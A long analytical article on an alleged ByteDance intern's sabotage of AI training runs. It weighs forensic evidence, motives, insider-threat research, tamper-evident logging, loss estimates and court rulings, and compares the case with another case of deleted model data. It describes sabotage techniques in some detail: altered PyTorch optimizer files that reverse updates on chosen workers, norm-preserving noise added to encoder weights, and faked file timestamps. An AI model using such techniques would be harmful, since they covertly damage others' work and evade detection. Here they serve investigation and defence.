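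The login records also have to cover the whole period in which the change could have happened. The script restored the file's modification date, so that date did not show when the change was made. If the container was three months old and the login records went back one month, they could not rule out an earlier visitor. Linux also keeps a separate change time, which it updates whenever a file's contents or permissions change and which the usual command for resetting dates cannot set. An examiner could have read it from the original container, but not from an ordinary copy, because a copy gets a new change time. No published account mentions this check.

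The colleagues say Tian left a hidden command channel on the shared storage that needed no login. If this is true, the login record is weaker evidence against Tian, because the change could have come through that channel. It would still be unclear who built the channel.

Someone with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit the login records stored there. It would be odd for a saboteur to restore file dates so carefully but leave his name in the login record. The most likely explanation is that the record was stored somewhere he could not reach, which would make it more trustworthy. Another is that someone other than Tian changed the file.

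Tian's answer about studying the code was plausible in July 2024, when he was taking part in the search for the fault, but it fits less well with what he says now. If the machine was running A's jobs, the login may have been one of the roughly five times he admits interfering, and his answer was at best incomplete. If it was not running them, his story about A does not explain the login. The reports do not say whether A had anything to do with that machine.

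### What the files prove

The files are stronger evidence than the login because they connect Tian to a set of tools. But members of the group could write to one another's directories, so a colleague could have put the files there. Storage systems normally record who owns each file, so a file saved by a colleague would carry that colleague's name unless someone with administrator rights had changed it. A backup from before 30 July that contained the files would be even better evidence, because it would show that nobody planted them after suspicion fell on Tian.

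Tian could also have copied the altered PyTorch files from a machine to examine them. That would explain clip_grad.py, a changed version of a library file, but not kill.py or why he had four files that differed in how often a worker would skip an exchange. It would also mean he had found what the whole team was looking for without telling anyone.

Some of the code could have had a legitimate use. The item called nonan replaced invalid numbers with zeros, according to *双面田柯宇*, and researchers sometimes do this to keep an experiment running. An optimizer that moves weights in the wrong direction on a few workers is much harder to justify. The files together are stronger evidence of tampering than any one of them alone.

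Tian evidently left the files in place after his boss questioned him on 30 July, though he had until the next day to delete them. This slightly favours him, because an innocent man would not have known there was anything to delete. But he may have felt safe once the team dropped the matter, or he may have deleted other files.

Company insiders told 凤凰网科技 that Tian repeatedly blamed another intern in 2024. He now admits that he used a program to stop or freeze someone's jobs, so it is no longer plausible that another person did everything. If somebody else altered PyTorch, then two people were secretly interfering with the group's training in the same summer, and the other person's tools ended up in Tian's directory. That is possible, but much less likely than Tian having done both.

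The admission doesn't show whose jobs Tian stopped. *双面田柯宇* reports that kill.py looked up a job by its trial number and ended it. ByteDance presumably knows who owned each trial, so if it also has records of which numbers the program received, it could check whether Tian stopped only A's jobs, as he says, or other people's too.

### From the tools to the failures

Finding the tools in Tian's directory does not prove that they caused every failure since March. The code matched the team's earlier problems, but the colleagues say it imitated ordinary faults. Jobs hang and losses jump in almost any large run, so the code would match the run's history whether or not anyone had used it.

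A rough calculation shows how much there was to explain. If ordinary failures continue at their usual rate, the share of failures with some additional cause is

additional share = 1 − ordinary rate ÷ observed rate

Based on Meta's experience with Llama 3, training on 800 GPUs, the size assumed earlier for Goku's runs, would have about 2.65 ordinary failures a week. Goku at first failed about every day and a half, or 4.7 times a week, so the ordinary rate would leave 44 per cent of its failures unexplained. Later it failed about every two and a half hours, or 67 times a week, which would leave 96 per cent unexplained. If Goku's new software doubled the ordinary rate, that rate would account for all the early failures but still leave 92 per cent of the later ones unexplained.

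So even if Tian did everything his colleagues allege, many of the early failures were probably ordinary. Nearly all the later ones need another explanation, which could be sabotage or a serious bug.

What happened afterwards would help decide between the two. At the later failure rate, a few days without failures on machines with clean software would have been strong evidence that the altered files had caused the failures. It would have been weaker evidence of who installed the files, particularly if the team cleaned the machines at the same time as Tian lost his access. ByteDance has not published Goku's failure rate for August.

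The reversed updates could provide a more specific test. *双面田柯宇* says that raw_adamw.py chose which blocks of weights to target with a fixed calculation based on the block's shape and the worker's number. An examiner could repeat the calculation and check old checkpoints for damage in exactly those blocks. A defective chip would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern. The test requires the damaged checkpoints, however, which the team may have deleted to save space.

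### The evidence for March

The case for March depends on the code record that the colleagues attribute to Tian, which shows noise being added to the text encoder's weights without changing their overall size. If the altered encoder that 快科技 describes still exists, an examiner can compare it with the public original. Accidental damage would almost never keep the overall size the same to several decimal places, so matching sizes would tie the file closely to this code.

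Code that added noise to a model would not prove intent, because researchers sometimes do this to test how much noise a model can tolerate, and keeping the size constant makes the comparison fairer. Someone could then have saved the result over the shared copy by mistake. The press descriptions leave out whether the code itself wrote to the shared file under the original name, which would be good evidence either way.

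The name on the record also needs checking, because Git, which ByteDance's code archive uses, takes the author's name from settings on the author's own computer, where anyone can enter a different name. The archive's server separately records which account uploaded the code, which is much harder to fake. Press reports do not make clear which of the two records the colleagues published.

ByteDance has not made the March allegation itself. Its disciplinary notice covers June and July, and so does its lawsuit, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company may have left out LlamaGen because the project used fewer than 100 GPUs and added little to the loss, or the colleagues may have found the record too late. The omission still weakens the colleagues' case for March, because ByteDance had the server records and a longer period of sabotage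 would have supported a larger claim.

### Records that identify a person

A cluster needs a few ordinary kinds of record to reliably tie tampering like this to one person. First, each person needs a separate account, even for work that requires administrator rights. Linux can label everything a user does with their original login identity and keep that label when they switch to administrator. The record then shows whose account used administrator rights to change PyTorch, not just that an administrator changed it.

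It also needs a history of changes to important files. Linux can log the time, program and user whenever a program opens a file in a chosen folder for writing. This works well for PyTorch's folder, which should hardly ever change, but would produce too many entries to manage for a folder of training data. Regular snapshots of the shared storage are more practical there. They narrow down when a file changed but don't show who changed it, so investigators can then check the logins from those hours.

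These records are useless if the suspect can rewrite them. Each machine should therefore send its entries at once to a separate computer that accepts new entries but refuses changes, run by people outside the research group. The log can also protect itself with a chain of fingerprints:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it, so anyone who had saved the latest fingerprint before the change could detect it. An administrator could still switch off logging on a machine, but the entries would stop at a known time, and the last ones would show who was logged in.

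If ByteDance kept login records for only 30 days, those from March would have been gone long before the team began to suspect anyone. To investigate the whole period the colleagues describe, it would have needed to keep them for at least five months.

### What would settle the dispute

The full judgment would show which facts the court accepted and which Tian conceded. He says he sincerely apologised in front of the judge, and the hearing record should show what he apologised for. But the judgment may not identify who changed each file, or cover LlamaGen at all.

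An outside examiner could probably learn more from ByteDance's investigation file, which should contain the login records, the dated copies of the files and Tian's answers to the security staff. Any recording of the Feishu meeting in which he says he explained himself would also help, since it would show what he admitted before the lawsuit. The examiner would need the whole file, because ByteDance is a party to that lawsuit and could release only the parts that help it.

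An independent examiner could determine whether the March entry in the code history was made then, from Tian's account, without seeing much of ByteDance's business. Git gives every saved version a fingerprint that depends on the version before it. Inserting a forged entry into the main history later would change every fingerprint after it, and old copies on colleagues' computers would no longer match. A forger could avoid this by putting the entry on a separate branch, so the examiner would also need the server's upload records. If the entry is genuine, Tian would have to explain why he wrote the code, and if it is not, the colleagues would lose their main evidence that the sabotage began with LlamaGen.

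## Motive, supervision and warning signs

ByteDance and Tian both trace the affair to how the group shared its GPUs. ByteDance blames Tian's dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources, but Tian says he had enough GPUs himself and acted because the group's leader let A, the newer intern, stop other people's jobs.

### A dispute over GPUs

ByteDance as a whole had plenty of chips. 虎嗅网 reports that market researchers estimate it bought about 230,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips in 2024, as many as Tencent and more than any other company except Microsoft. A single team could still run short, at ByteDance or elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, said when he left the company in 2024 that his team had often been "struggling for compute".

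Tian says the group's leader went "begging" (化缘, a monk's word for collecting alms) to get GPUs for the VAR extension. The project ended up with more than 1,000, which supports his claim that he had enough. But he depended on GPUs that the leader had obtained by persuasion and that management could take back. According to 字母榜, the former colleagues say he was very short of computing power in March 2024. The two sides may mean different things by "short", since a researcher with 1,000 GPUs may still want more. Nobody has published records of how long his jobs waited in the queue, which would help show how short he was.

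ByteDance's explanation and Tian's overlap more than they seem to. ByteDance's notice said he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, not that he wanted more GPUs for himself. That also describes Tian's explanation, in which he was angry that A had too many GPUs and that the leader did nothing about it. ByteDance's security staff had questioned Tian before the notice came out, so it may be a short version of his own explanation.

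When the podcast host asked whether A's behaviour resembled his own, Tian said it did not, because A had administrator rights and was more open about it. If so, A may have been stopping jobs with the leader's approval, perhaps to enforce priorities that Tian disliked. Tian's quarrel would then have been with the leader's decisions as much as with A. Hurt pride may also have played a part, because A was a newcomer with rights that Tian, the group's longest-serving intern, says he lacked, but this is a guess.

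A apparently saw the matter as a fight over resources. According to *投资田柯宇的人，才不需要听谁的道德提示呢* (2026), an opinion column by 花儿街参考, Tian says that the intern he affected most set up a website and wrote to the NeurIPS organisers that Tian's results came from seizing that intern's resources. Tian denies this. The dates partly support him, because the VAR paper went online in the spring of 2024 and GPUs taken in June or July could not have produced its original results.

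Tian's secrecy is harder to reconcile with his account. Five secret interventions could free some GPUs for a few hours, but they could not teach anyone a lesson. If A did not know why the jobs kept stopping, A had no reason to behave better and would just restart them.

### LlamaGen in March

A dispute over GPUs poorly explains the alleged attack on LlamaGen. The project used fewer than 100 GPUs, so even shutting it down completely would have increased the VAR extension's supply by less than a tenth. Noise in the text encoder would not have shut the project down. The failed runs still used its GPUs, and the author had to repeat them. According to 凤凰网科技, the former colleagues themselves wrote that LlamaGen did not yet involve large-scale competition for computing power.

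*双面田柯宇* uses the same figure against Tian, arguing that LlamaGen was too small a project to be a monopoly he could rebel against. This argument works only if he damaged LlamaGen, which he denies. His explanation covers stopping A's jobs for about ten days, and LlamaGen's size is irrelevant to that. But if the March code record is genuine and he used the code against LlamaGen, his story about A explains at most part of what he did.

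Rivalry would better explain what happened in March. LlamaGen and VAR were competing autoregressive methods for generating images, and Tian was extending VAR to generate them from captions, which LlamaGen was also being trained to do. The damaged encoder affected that part of LlamaGen. 虎嗅网 notes that VAR's paper appeared a few weeks later, without saying outright that the two were connected. However, no published message or witness account shows that Tian regarded LlamaGen as a threat, and Jiang Yi led both projects, so the same small group would have benefited if either succeeded.

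### Goku in June

ByteDance's explanation fits the summer attacks much better than the earlier tampering. Its notice dates the attacks to June and July, and GPUs began to move from the VAR extension to Goku in June. But the colleagues say the tampering was already shifting to Goku in May, which a decision made in June cannot have caused. Perhaps the resentment began earlier. Before April, the VAR extension was the group's main large project, so even an equal split with Goku may have felt like a loss.

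If Tian hoped to win the GPUs back by making Goku fail, the plan did not work. Goku got more GPUs and engineers, as Tian would have seen in the debugging meetings. Someone acting out of anger might have continued the sabotage anyway.

Tian says he wanted A's excess GPUs to go back to the others, but freezing a job, which he says his program could do, would have delayed that. He may have been speaking loosely, or the cluster may have reclaimed GPUs from idle jobs quickly. *双面田柯宇* argues more broadly that the alleged sabotage wasted GPUs instead of releasing them for weaker colleagues. Wasting GPUs would not have helped someone who wanted them for himself either, so the argument counts against both greed and a wish to help colleagues, leaving resentment or rivalry as the remaining explanations.

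The former colleagues are the only source for LlamaGen's GPU count, the equal split, the move in June and Tian's shortage in March. ByteDance has confirmed his dissatisfaction but none of the GPU figures. *双面田柯宇* adds that the June decision left him anxious and resentful, but doesn't name anyone who saw this. The claim that the group complained about A comes from Tian.

### What research on saboteurs found

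CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent more than two decades studying people who sabotage their employers' computers. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes its early work with the US Secret Service on 49 American cases from 1996 to 2002. The researchers took the cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and traced each one back from the damage to when the person first had the idea.

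| Finding | Share of cases | Tian's case |
|---|---|---|
| Had a grievance beforehand | 85% | Yes, according to both ByteDance and Tian |
| Reacted to a particular event or series of events | 92% | Possibly A's conduct or the loss of GPUs |
| Had already behaved in a worrying way | 80% | None reported |
| Had told others of anger or a wish to do harm | 58% | None reported, though he says the group complained |
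| Had a disciplinary record with the organisation | 31% | None reported |
| Had been arrested before | 30% | None reported |
| Had already left the organisation | 59% | No |

Somebody at work had noticed the worrying behaviour in nearly all the cases where it occurred. The most common trigger was losing the job, which cannot apply to Tian, who was still working at ByteDance. About 20 of the 49 saboteurs were current employees or contractors, but Keeney and colleagues give no separate figures for their grievances or behaviour.

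Later work at CERT drew on more cases. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) describes a collection of 150 insider cases and a model, MERIT, of how sabotage develops as an organisation's policies, practices and technology interact. According to the trade publication IT World Canada, CERT found that stressful events such as clashes with the boss and reorganisations often came before the sabotage. It also found that most saboteurs had personal problems, for example with debt, alcohol or anger, and that many were late, argued, worked badly or broke security rules.

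The move of GPUs to Goku was a kind of reorganisation, but Tian otherwise fits this pattern poorly. No press report mentions lateness, arguments or warnings, and the colleagues said he came to the meetings and reported steady progress every week.

However, the studies are seriously limited because they include only people who were caught and reported. Keeney and colleagues say that their cases may not represent the rest, and that companies keep quiet about some attacks to avoid bad publicity or because they lack evidence. In *Insider Threats*, a comment on the study, the security specialist Schneier points out that disruption is easier to notice than theft, and he worries more about less obvious attacks. Sabotage that looks like a faulty GPU is one example. If nobody had opened the right file on 30 July, Goku's trouble might never have been recognized as sabotage.

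The motives are also largely other people's conclusions. The researchers interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but only one of the saboteurs. Colleagues who know what someone did will remember complaints they would otherwise have forgotten. The press coverage of Tian has the same problem. A 虎嗅网 columnist recalls that as a first-year student he won a speed contest among 800 coursework programs and wrote that he had used many "tricks, hacks" and optimisations. The columnist takes this as a sign of someone who looks for gaps in the rules, but plenty of good programmers would have written the same note.

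A manager would also need to know how common these signs are among people who never sabotage anything, and the study had no such comparison group. Take a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, 10 of them future saboteurs. If 85 per cent of the saboteurs have a grievance, and so do 20 per cent of everyone else, then

share of aggrieved employees who are saboteurs = 8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 1,998) ≈ 0.4 per cent

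More than 99 of every 100 people the manager suspected would be innocent, so a grievance is a good reason to talk to someone but not to investigate them.

### What a manager could have noticed

If Tian's account is right, the leader already knew that one intern was stopping other people's jobs and did not step in. Tian also says that one colleague stopped submitting jobs because of A. The change would have shown up in a list of each person's GPU use. It could have had an innocent explanation, but asking the colleague would have been enough to find out.

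If the former colleagues are right, Tian's project showed more warning signs than his behaviour did. The demo that allegedly ran PixArt was open to the group every day, and the heads of related projects tried it several times. Testers wondered why city buildings kept appearing in the background. Tian had given the engineers who installed the demo a packaged program whose code they could not read, so they could not check what it did. After his dismissal, his direct supervisor examined the real model and its logs and found serious problems in its training. The supervisor could have looked at the same logs in June. Poor performance is one of CERT's warning signs, but a convincing demo would have hidden it. 快科技 stresses that this accusation comes from one side and still needs the original evidence and a court's findings.

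It isn't clear how closely anyone supervised the extension. 虎嗅网 reports that Jiang Yi claims on a personal web page to have led the original VAR from first concept to implementation, so that project at least had an involved senior researcher. A project with 1,000 GPUs uses 168,000 GPU-hours a week, so somebody other than the person in charge should regularly load the latest checkpoint and generate a few images from it, which might take an hour. This check would have exposed a fake demo in the first week and given the leader a reason to look harder at Tian's work, though it would not have revealed altered library code on Goku's machines.

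### Queues, rules and complaints

A better GPU queue would have removed much of what Tian says he was angry about. Each person could have a published quota and borrow idle GPUs beyond it. If an intern with a quota of 64 borrowed another 64, and someone whose quota included those GPUs submitted a job, the scheduling software would signal the intern's program to save a checkpoint, then stop it a few minutes later. Nobody would have to stop it by hand, and everyone could see who was using which GPUs and why. The software would have corrected any overuse by A, and Tian could have seen whether A was entitled to those GPUs.

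However, people can still dislike a decision when the figures are open. Tian would have seen exactly how much the VAR extension was losing to Goku, but management would still have had to explain why, and preferably say when it would review the split.

Someone will sometimes need to stop a job by hand, for example when it is flooding the network. If LatePost is right, the group's custom was to talk to the job's owner first, but a conversation leaves no record and people may remember it differently. A written rule could name the few people allowed to stop jobs and require them to give a reason, which would go to the job's owner automatically. Under such a rule, either A's conduct would have been allowed or the leader would have had clear grounds to revoke A's rights. The rule would also make secret interference easier to spot, because a job killed without a reason being sent would look suspicious.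 It would not help against damaged encoders or altered PyTorch files.

Keeney and colleagues recommend formal grievance procedures for employees. Interns need a procedure outside their own group. In a group like this, the leader may control an intern's GPUs, influence the order of authors on a paper and decide who gets a job offer, so complaining about the leader's inaction is risky. Someone from another team could take the complaint and reply within a week. This might have prevented the sabotage if Tian was telling the truth, but it would have made no difference if he made up the grievance afterwards or was really trying to hold back a rival.

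Harsher penalties would probably do less to prevent sabotage. In the American cases, 85 per cent of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be, and Tian says he was very impulsive.

### Why vetting would probably have missed him

Companies often screen recruits more strictly after a case like this. A search for past arrests would have missed about 70 per cent of the saboteurs in the American study, most of whom were full-time employees in technical jobs. It would presumably have found nothing on Tian either. He had interned at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, from his second year at university, and was the first author of two NeurIPS papers as an undergraduate. According to 凤凰网科技, he also reviewed papers for three leading AI conferences.

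The timing is a bigger problem for vetting than his record. ByteDance hired him in 2021, three years before A arrived and Goku started, so a check then could not have found the conflicts that supposedly drove him. A second check in early 2024 would have shown that he was the group's longest-serving intern and that the group trusted him to lead its main large project.

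## The losses, the lawsuit and what followed

After dismissing Tian in August 2024, ByteDance at first left any further punishment to his university. Company insiders told 凤凰网科技 that he then kept denying the attack and seemed not to realise he had done anything wrong, so the company sued to show that it was serious and to deter others. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November.

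ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang Qingchu and Jin Yiling's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Companies and employees often sue each other in China, but a Reuters report in Insurance Journal describes a suit against an intern for so much money as unusual.

The claim was ByteDance's first figure for the damage. It is about a ninth of the $10 million in the rumours, which supports the company's complaint that they were exaggerated. But a claim covers only what a company hopes to recover from one person, and ByteDance may have believed it had lost more.

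### The claim in computing time

ByteDance has not published a breakdown of the 8 million yuan. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought it matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If all of it were computing power, the amount would be

GPU-hours = claim ÷ price of one GPU for one hour

According to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇*, Goku ran on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market. The price ByteDance paid for them in 2024 is not public, so the prices below are assumptions. The last column uses the 800 GPUs assumed earlier for Goku's runs.

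| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $1.1 million | Time on 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,100,000 | 57 days |
| $2 | 550,000 | 29 days |
| $4 | 275,000 | 14 days |

At $2 per GPU-hour, ByteDance's claim was equivalent to about a month of Goku's computing. That is not excessive if the former colleagues are right. In June and July, the months named in the disciplinary notice, 800 GPUs would have supplied 1.17 million GPU-hours. Interruptions every two and a half hours would have wasted about 30 per cent of that, or 350,000 GPU-hours, worth 5.1 million yuan. Losing two weeks of otherwise useful training to damaged checkpoints would have wasted another 190,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to about 7.8 million yuan. This estimate is close to the claim partly by luck, because the failures were not at their worst for the whole two months and the size of the runs is a guess.

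Tian's account implies a far smaller loss. If A's jobs used 200 GPUs and each of the five interventions wasted 45 minutes, the total loss would be 750 GPU-hours, or about 11,000 yuan. Larger jobs, or jobs left frozen overnight, would raise that figure considerably, but the losses implied by the two accounts would still differ by a factor of at least ten and perhaps several hundred.

### Staff time and delay

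The sabotage cost ByteDance staff time as well as computing power. During the worst one or two months, engineers in three cities watched Goku's runs around the clock, and LatePost's interviewees say the search at times involved about a hundred people. As an illustration, if 30 engineers lost half their working time for two months, and each cost the company 60,000 yuan a month, the lost work was worth 1.8 million yuan. This suggests that staff time was a substantial cost, though probably smaller than that of the GPUs.

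The delay could have cost ByteDance much more, but that loss is very hard to estimate. ByteDance presented two other video generators, PixelDance and Seaweed, on 24 September 2024, according to 虎嗅网, and Goku did not become public until the following year. To claim for lost business, ByteDance would have had to show that, without the sabotage, Goku would have reached customers sooner and earned money that the other two models did not. It would also have had to reconcile that claim with its public statement in October that the interference had not affected its commercial projects.

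The alleged fake demo could have wasted even more computing power than the interruptions. The former colleagues say it hid the poor state of the VAR extension, and that the team later had to redo much of the work in a project called Infinity. If the VAR extension used 1,000 GPUs, and an honest demo had led managers to stop or repair it a month earlier, ByteDance would have saved 720,000 GPU-hours, more than its whole claim would buy at $2 an hour. Press reports of the lawsuit mention only the tampering in June and July. The colleagues say they discovered the substitution in August, so ByteDance could have known about it when it sued.

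According to 凤凰网科技, the interns who worked on LlamaGen and Goku describe heavy psychological pressure and months of wasted work. A doctoral student who loses a spring's work may publish later or be beaten to a result by a competitor. ByteDance sued for its own losses, and no report mentions a suit by any of the students.

### The first ruling

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan tort (wrongful harm) claim and its demand for a public apology, 凤凰网科技 reports. At $2 per GPU-hour, the award would pay for 800 GPUs for less than two days.

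No report gives the date of the ruling. DoNews places it shortly before the NeurIPS award, but that would have left the court nine days to hear and decide a disputed case. The site probably confused the order of events. The court had ruled by 8 October 2026, when Chinese outlets summarised Bloomberg's description of the ruling.

It is also unclear how much Tian has to pay in total. Bloomberg, which read a copy of the ruling, reported that the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and confiscated all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's summary. 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026) is clearer that the wages are additional, stating that he "must also" give them up. Tian said on the podcast that the 500,000 yuan equals his pay for three years as an intern plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, which suggests that the wages are already included.

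The figures are consistent with his version. Without the 20,000 yuan that ByteDance wanted for expenses, 480,000 yuan remsains, or about 13,300 a month over three years, which is a believable wage for a technical intern in Beijing. The judge may have used his pay to measure the damages, and a journalist may then have listed the same money twice. If the wages are in addition to the damages, and Tian has described their size correctly, the ruling costs him nearly a million yuan.

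Bloomberg's version deserves somewhat more weight because its reporter had the text and no stake in the case. But the two Chinese summaries translate the same article, so they count as one source, and a small difference in the English wording could change which version is right. Even the higher total is about an eighth of what ByteDance wanted.

Tian has called the award fair and said he accepts it. ByteDance appealed. LatePost reported on 23 October 2026 that the appeal was still open, and no later decision has become public. In China, the appeal court can re-examine both the facts and the law on the points under appeal, and its judgment is normally final.

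### Breach of contract, tort and proof of loss

Chinese courts generally treat a student intern as a party to an ordinary civil contract, not as an employee under labour law. Tian's internship agreement with ByteDance was such a contract, and the company ended it when it dismissed him. This simplified the case for ByteDance in one way, because labour law limits what an employer can deduct from an employee's wages for damage at work, and those limits would not clearly protect an intern.

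To win on breach of contract, ByteDance had to show that Tian broke the agreement, but it did not normally have to prove that he meant harm. He admits entering another intern's programs and stopping them, which was probably enough. To win in tort, the company had to prove a wrongful act, fault, a loss, and that the act caused the loss. When one act is both a breach and a tort, China's Civil Code lets the injured party choose which claim to bring. Reports describe the 8 million yuan as compensation for a tort, so ByteDance must either have argued breach as well or changed its claim during the case.

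The judge may have rejected the tort claim without believing Tian's account, either because the act was proved but the size of the loss was not, or because the contract was a sufficient basis. The request for an apology probably failed along with the tort claim, because Chinese courts mostly order apologies for harm to someone's reputation or other personal rights.

The change from tort to contract doesn't explain the low sum, because damages for breach of contract in China also cover the actual loss, including lost profit, up to what the party in breach could have foreseen when signing. A possible explanation comes from 字母榜's summary of Tian's account, which describes the award as 酌定, meaning that the court set the amount at its own discretion. Chinese judges do this when they are satisfied that somebody suffered a loss but cannot calculate it from the evidence.

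ByteDance would have had real trouble calculating it. The company needed three numbers:

loss = wasted GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour × share of the waste that Tian caused

The software that assigns GPUs normally records how long each job ran, so ByteDance could probably work out how much GPU time it lost on jobs that stopped. The loss is harder to measure for jobs that kept running with damaged updates, because some of that training may still have been useful.

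The price of the lost computing time depends on who owned the GPUs. Goku had priority for newly rented GPUs, and ByteDance could show invoices for those. The GPUs it already owned would have cost nearly as much if they had stood idle all summer. The company lost the work those GPUs could have done, and a defendant can argue that this work had no market price. A court could use the rental price of a similar GPU, but both sides would then dispute which rental contract was comparable.

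The last number is the hardest to prove. ByteDance would have had to subtract the ordinary failures, then show that Tian had caused the rest, rather than a bug. If he conceded in court only what he conceded on the podcast, the judge had an admitted breach with a small provable loss, and a claim hundreds of times larger than that loss. The round figure of 500,000 yuan looks like a compromise between the two amounts.

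### The engineer who went to prison

Another 2024 case, in which a Beijing engineer erased 89 terabytes of an employer's data, ended very differently. The engineer, identified in reports only by the surname Wang, worked on AI-made short dramas at a technology company in the city's Dongcheng district. Legal Daily's *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审* (2026), which describes the case, is based on information from the district's prosecutors.

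Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the company told Wang's department three times to move its data from an old cluster to a new one, and said the department would lose its right to use the old cluster. Everyone, including Wang, confirmed receipt. On the afternoon of 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster with his existing account and looked for his department's folder, which was gone. He opened the AI games department's folder instead and tried to list its contents. When the system was slow to respond, he cancelled the request, used full administrator rights to enter a command to delete everything in the folder without a confirmation prompt, and went home.

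The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected models for rendering and for generating 3D objects from text, as well as their training data, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Legal Daily reports that the department recovered most of the data after working on nothing else for nearly 20 days. The article's opening claim that a whole line of research was ruined therefore overstates the lasting damage.

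Wang said he had deleted the files by mistake, believing the cluster was no longer in use. Prosecutors found messages between him and an outsider called Gao, for whom he had agreed to train models on the company's GPUs. The two had discussed changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the folder to make room for this private work.

They then had to show that an AI model is a "computer information system" under criminal law. They argued that it is one because it combines hardware, software and data. The models in this case ran on the company's cluster, processed data according to a learning algorithm and stored the results as parameters. The court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. The appeal court upheld the conviction,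 prison sentence and payment order on 26 June 2026. Its ruling, quoted in 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026), found the evidence sufficient and the sentence appropriate.

A loss of 204,000 yuan can bring a severe sentence because the legal thresholds are low. Article 286 of China's Criminal Law allows up to five years in prison for serious consequences and more than five for especially serious ones. A 2011 interpretation by the country's highest court and its highest prosecutors' office sets these levels at economic losses of 10,000 and 50,000 yuan, including the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. The company's auditors found that the recovery cost more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing.

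Wang's employer therefore recovered all the losses its auditors had counted, while ByteDance recovered about 6 per cent of its claim. Repair costs are easier to prove than the value of spoiled research, because a company can add up what it spent on wages and computing between the damage and the recovery of the data. Goku's engineers did not know for months that they were repairing sabotage, so they had no reason to track those costs.

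### Why the two cases went differently

The amount ByteDance claimed was 160 times the threshold for especially serious consequences, large enough for a criminal case against Tian. His alleged conduct may fall under Article 286, which also covers interfering with a system's functions and altering programs stored in it. The colleagues allege that he replaced PyTorch files on a training machine. That would fit the description more easily than Wang's case did, because there would be no need to argue about whether a model is a system.

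Wang's employer went to the police on 22 October 2024, seven weeks after the deletion, but there is no report that ByteDance filed a criminal complaint. The lawyers quoted by TechNode thought ByteDance could still pursue criminal charges if it had evidence of intentional damage. The company has not explained its choice. It may have judged its evidence too weak for the higher standard of a criminal trial, wanted to spare a student, or preferred to keep investigators out of its systems.

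The evidence was also simpler in Wang's case. One command did all the damage, staff traced it to one computer while it was still running, and the missing files were obvious. The case against Tian requires connecting several programs with months of intermittent faults. But prosecutors would have had less to prove about Tian's intent, because Wang denied acting deliberately and Tian does not, at least for the jobs he admits stopping.

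The civil ruling decided a contract claim and did not determine whether Tian committed a crime, though DoNews describes it as a finding that Tian's conduct was a breach of contract and fell short of a crime. No prosecutor is reported to have charged Tian with a crime.

每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) calls Wang's conviction the first to show how criminal law protects an AI company's main assets. Chinese courts are not bound by precedent as British or American courts are. But a company deciding whether to go to the police now has an example to cite, which ByteDance did not have in 2024.

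### The university, the industry and the prize

ByteDance reported Tian to Peking University and to two industry groups, the Sunshine Integrity Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance. Companies use groups like these to warn one another about people they have dismissed. The warning, or the publicity, seems to have affected his job prospects. 虎嗅网 reports that a company that develops large models offered him a job and later withdrew the offer. He describes the months after his dismissal as an "endless night". The university's response is unknown, but it did not expel him, since he graduated in the summer of 2025.

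On 4 December 2024, nine days after the Haidian court accepted the lawsuit, news came that VAR had won a best paper award at NeurIPS. TechNode's *Sued ex-intern from ByteDance reportedly wins an award at the Olympics of AI* (2024) noted that the paper came from the same ByteDance department whose training Tian had allegedly disrupted. Tian said on the podcast that his first thought was that he might at least find a job, but that he felt little joy as he faced a lawsuit and a public scandal.

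Critics published an open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, asking ByteDance to work with the organisers to withdraw the prize. They argued that the award implied academic honours could outweigh serious problems in research conduct. They also thought it was unfair to ByteDance's other researchers, who had achieved good results while following the rules. NeurIPS replied that it judges only a paper's scientific value and does not consider the authors separately.

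The organisers' position is defensible. A prize for a paper signals to other researchers that the work is worth reading, and VAR's method works no worse because its first author sabotaged other people's training jobs. His four co-authors would have lost the award too. ByteDance has published the code, so outsiders can test the method, and its own researchers built Infinity on it. But the letter's writers are right that a best paper award also rewards people by helping them get jobs and money, whatever the judges intend.

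The objection would be much stronger if the paper's results were false. According to 字母榜, the former colleagues conclude from the PixArt demo that the prize-winning work contains serious fabrication. But the demo belonged to the later extension, and the prize was for the original version. If the demo was fake, that would be a reason to recheck the paper's figures, but it wouldn't prove them false.

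### A company worth $200 million

Tian set up Beijing Lantan Network Technology in February 2026. He held 60 per cent, and five others, several of whom had studied with him at Beihang, held 8 per cent each. The company develops world models, which predict how objects move and how their surroundings change, for uses such as robots, self-driving cars and interactive video. By October it had about ten staff, including former ByteDance employees, but no product. It had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million from investors including 5Y Capital (五源资本) and IDG Capital. Both firms confirmed to Bloomberg that they had invested and declined to say more.

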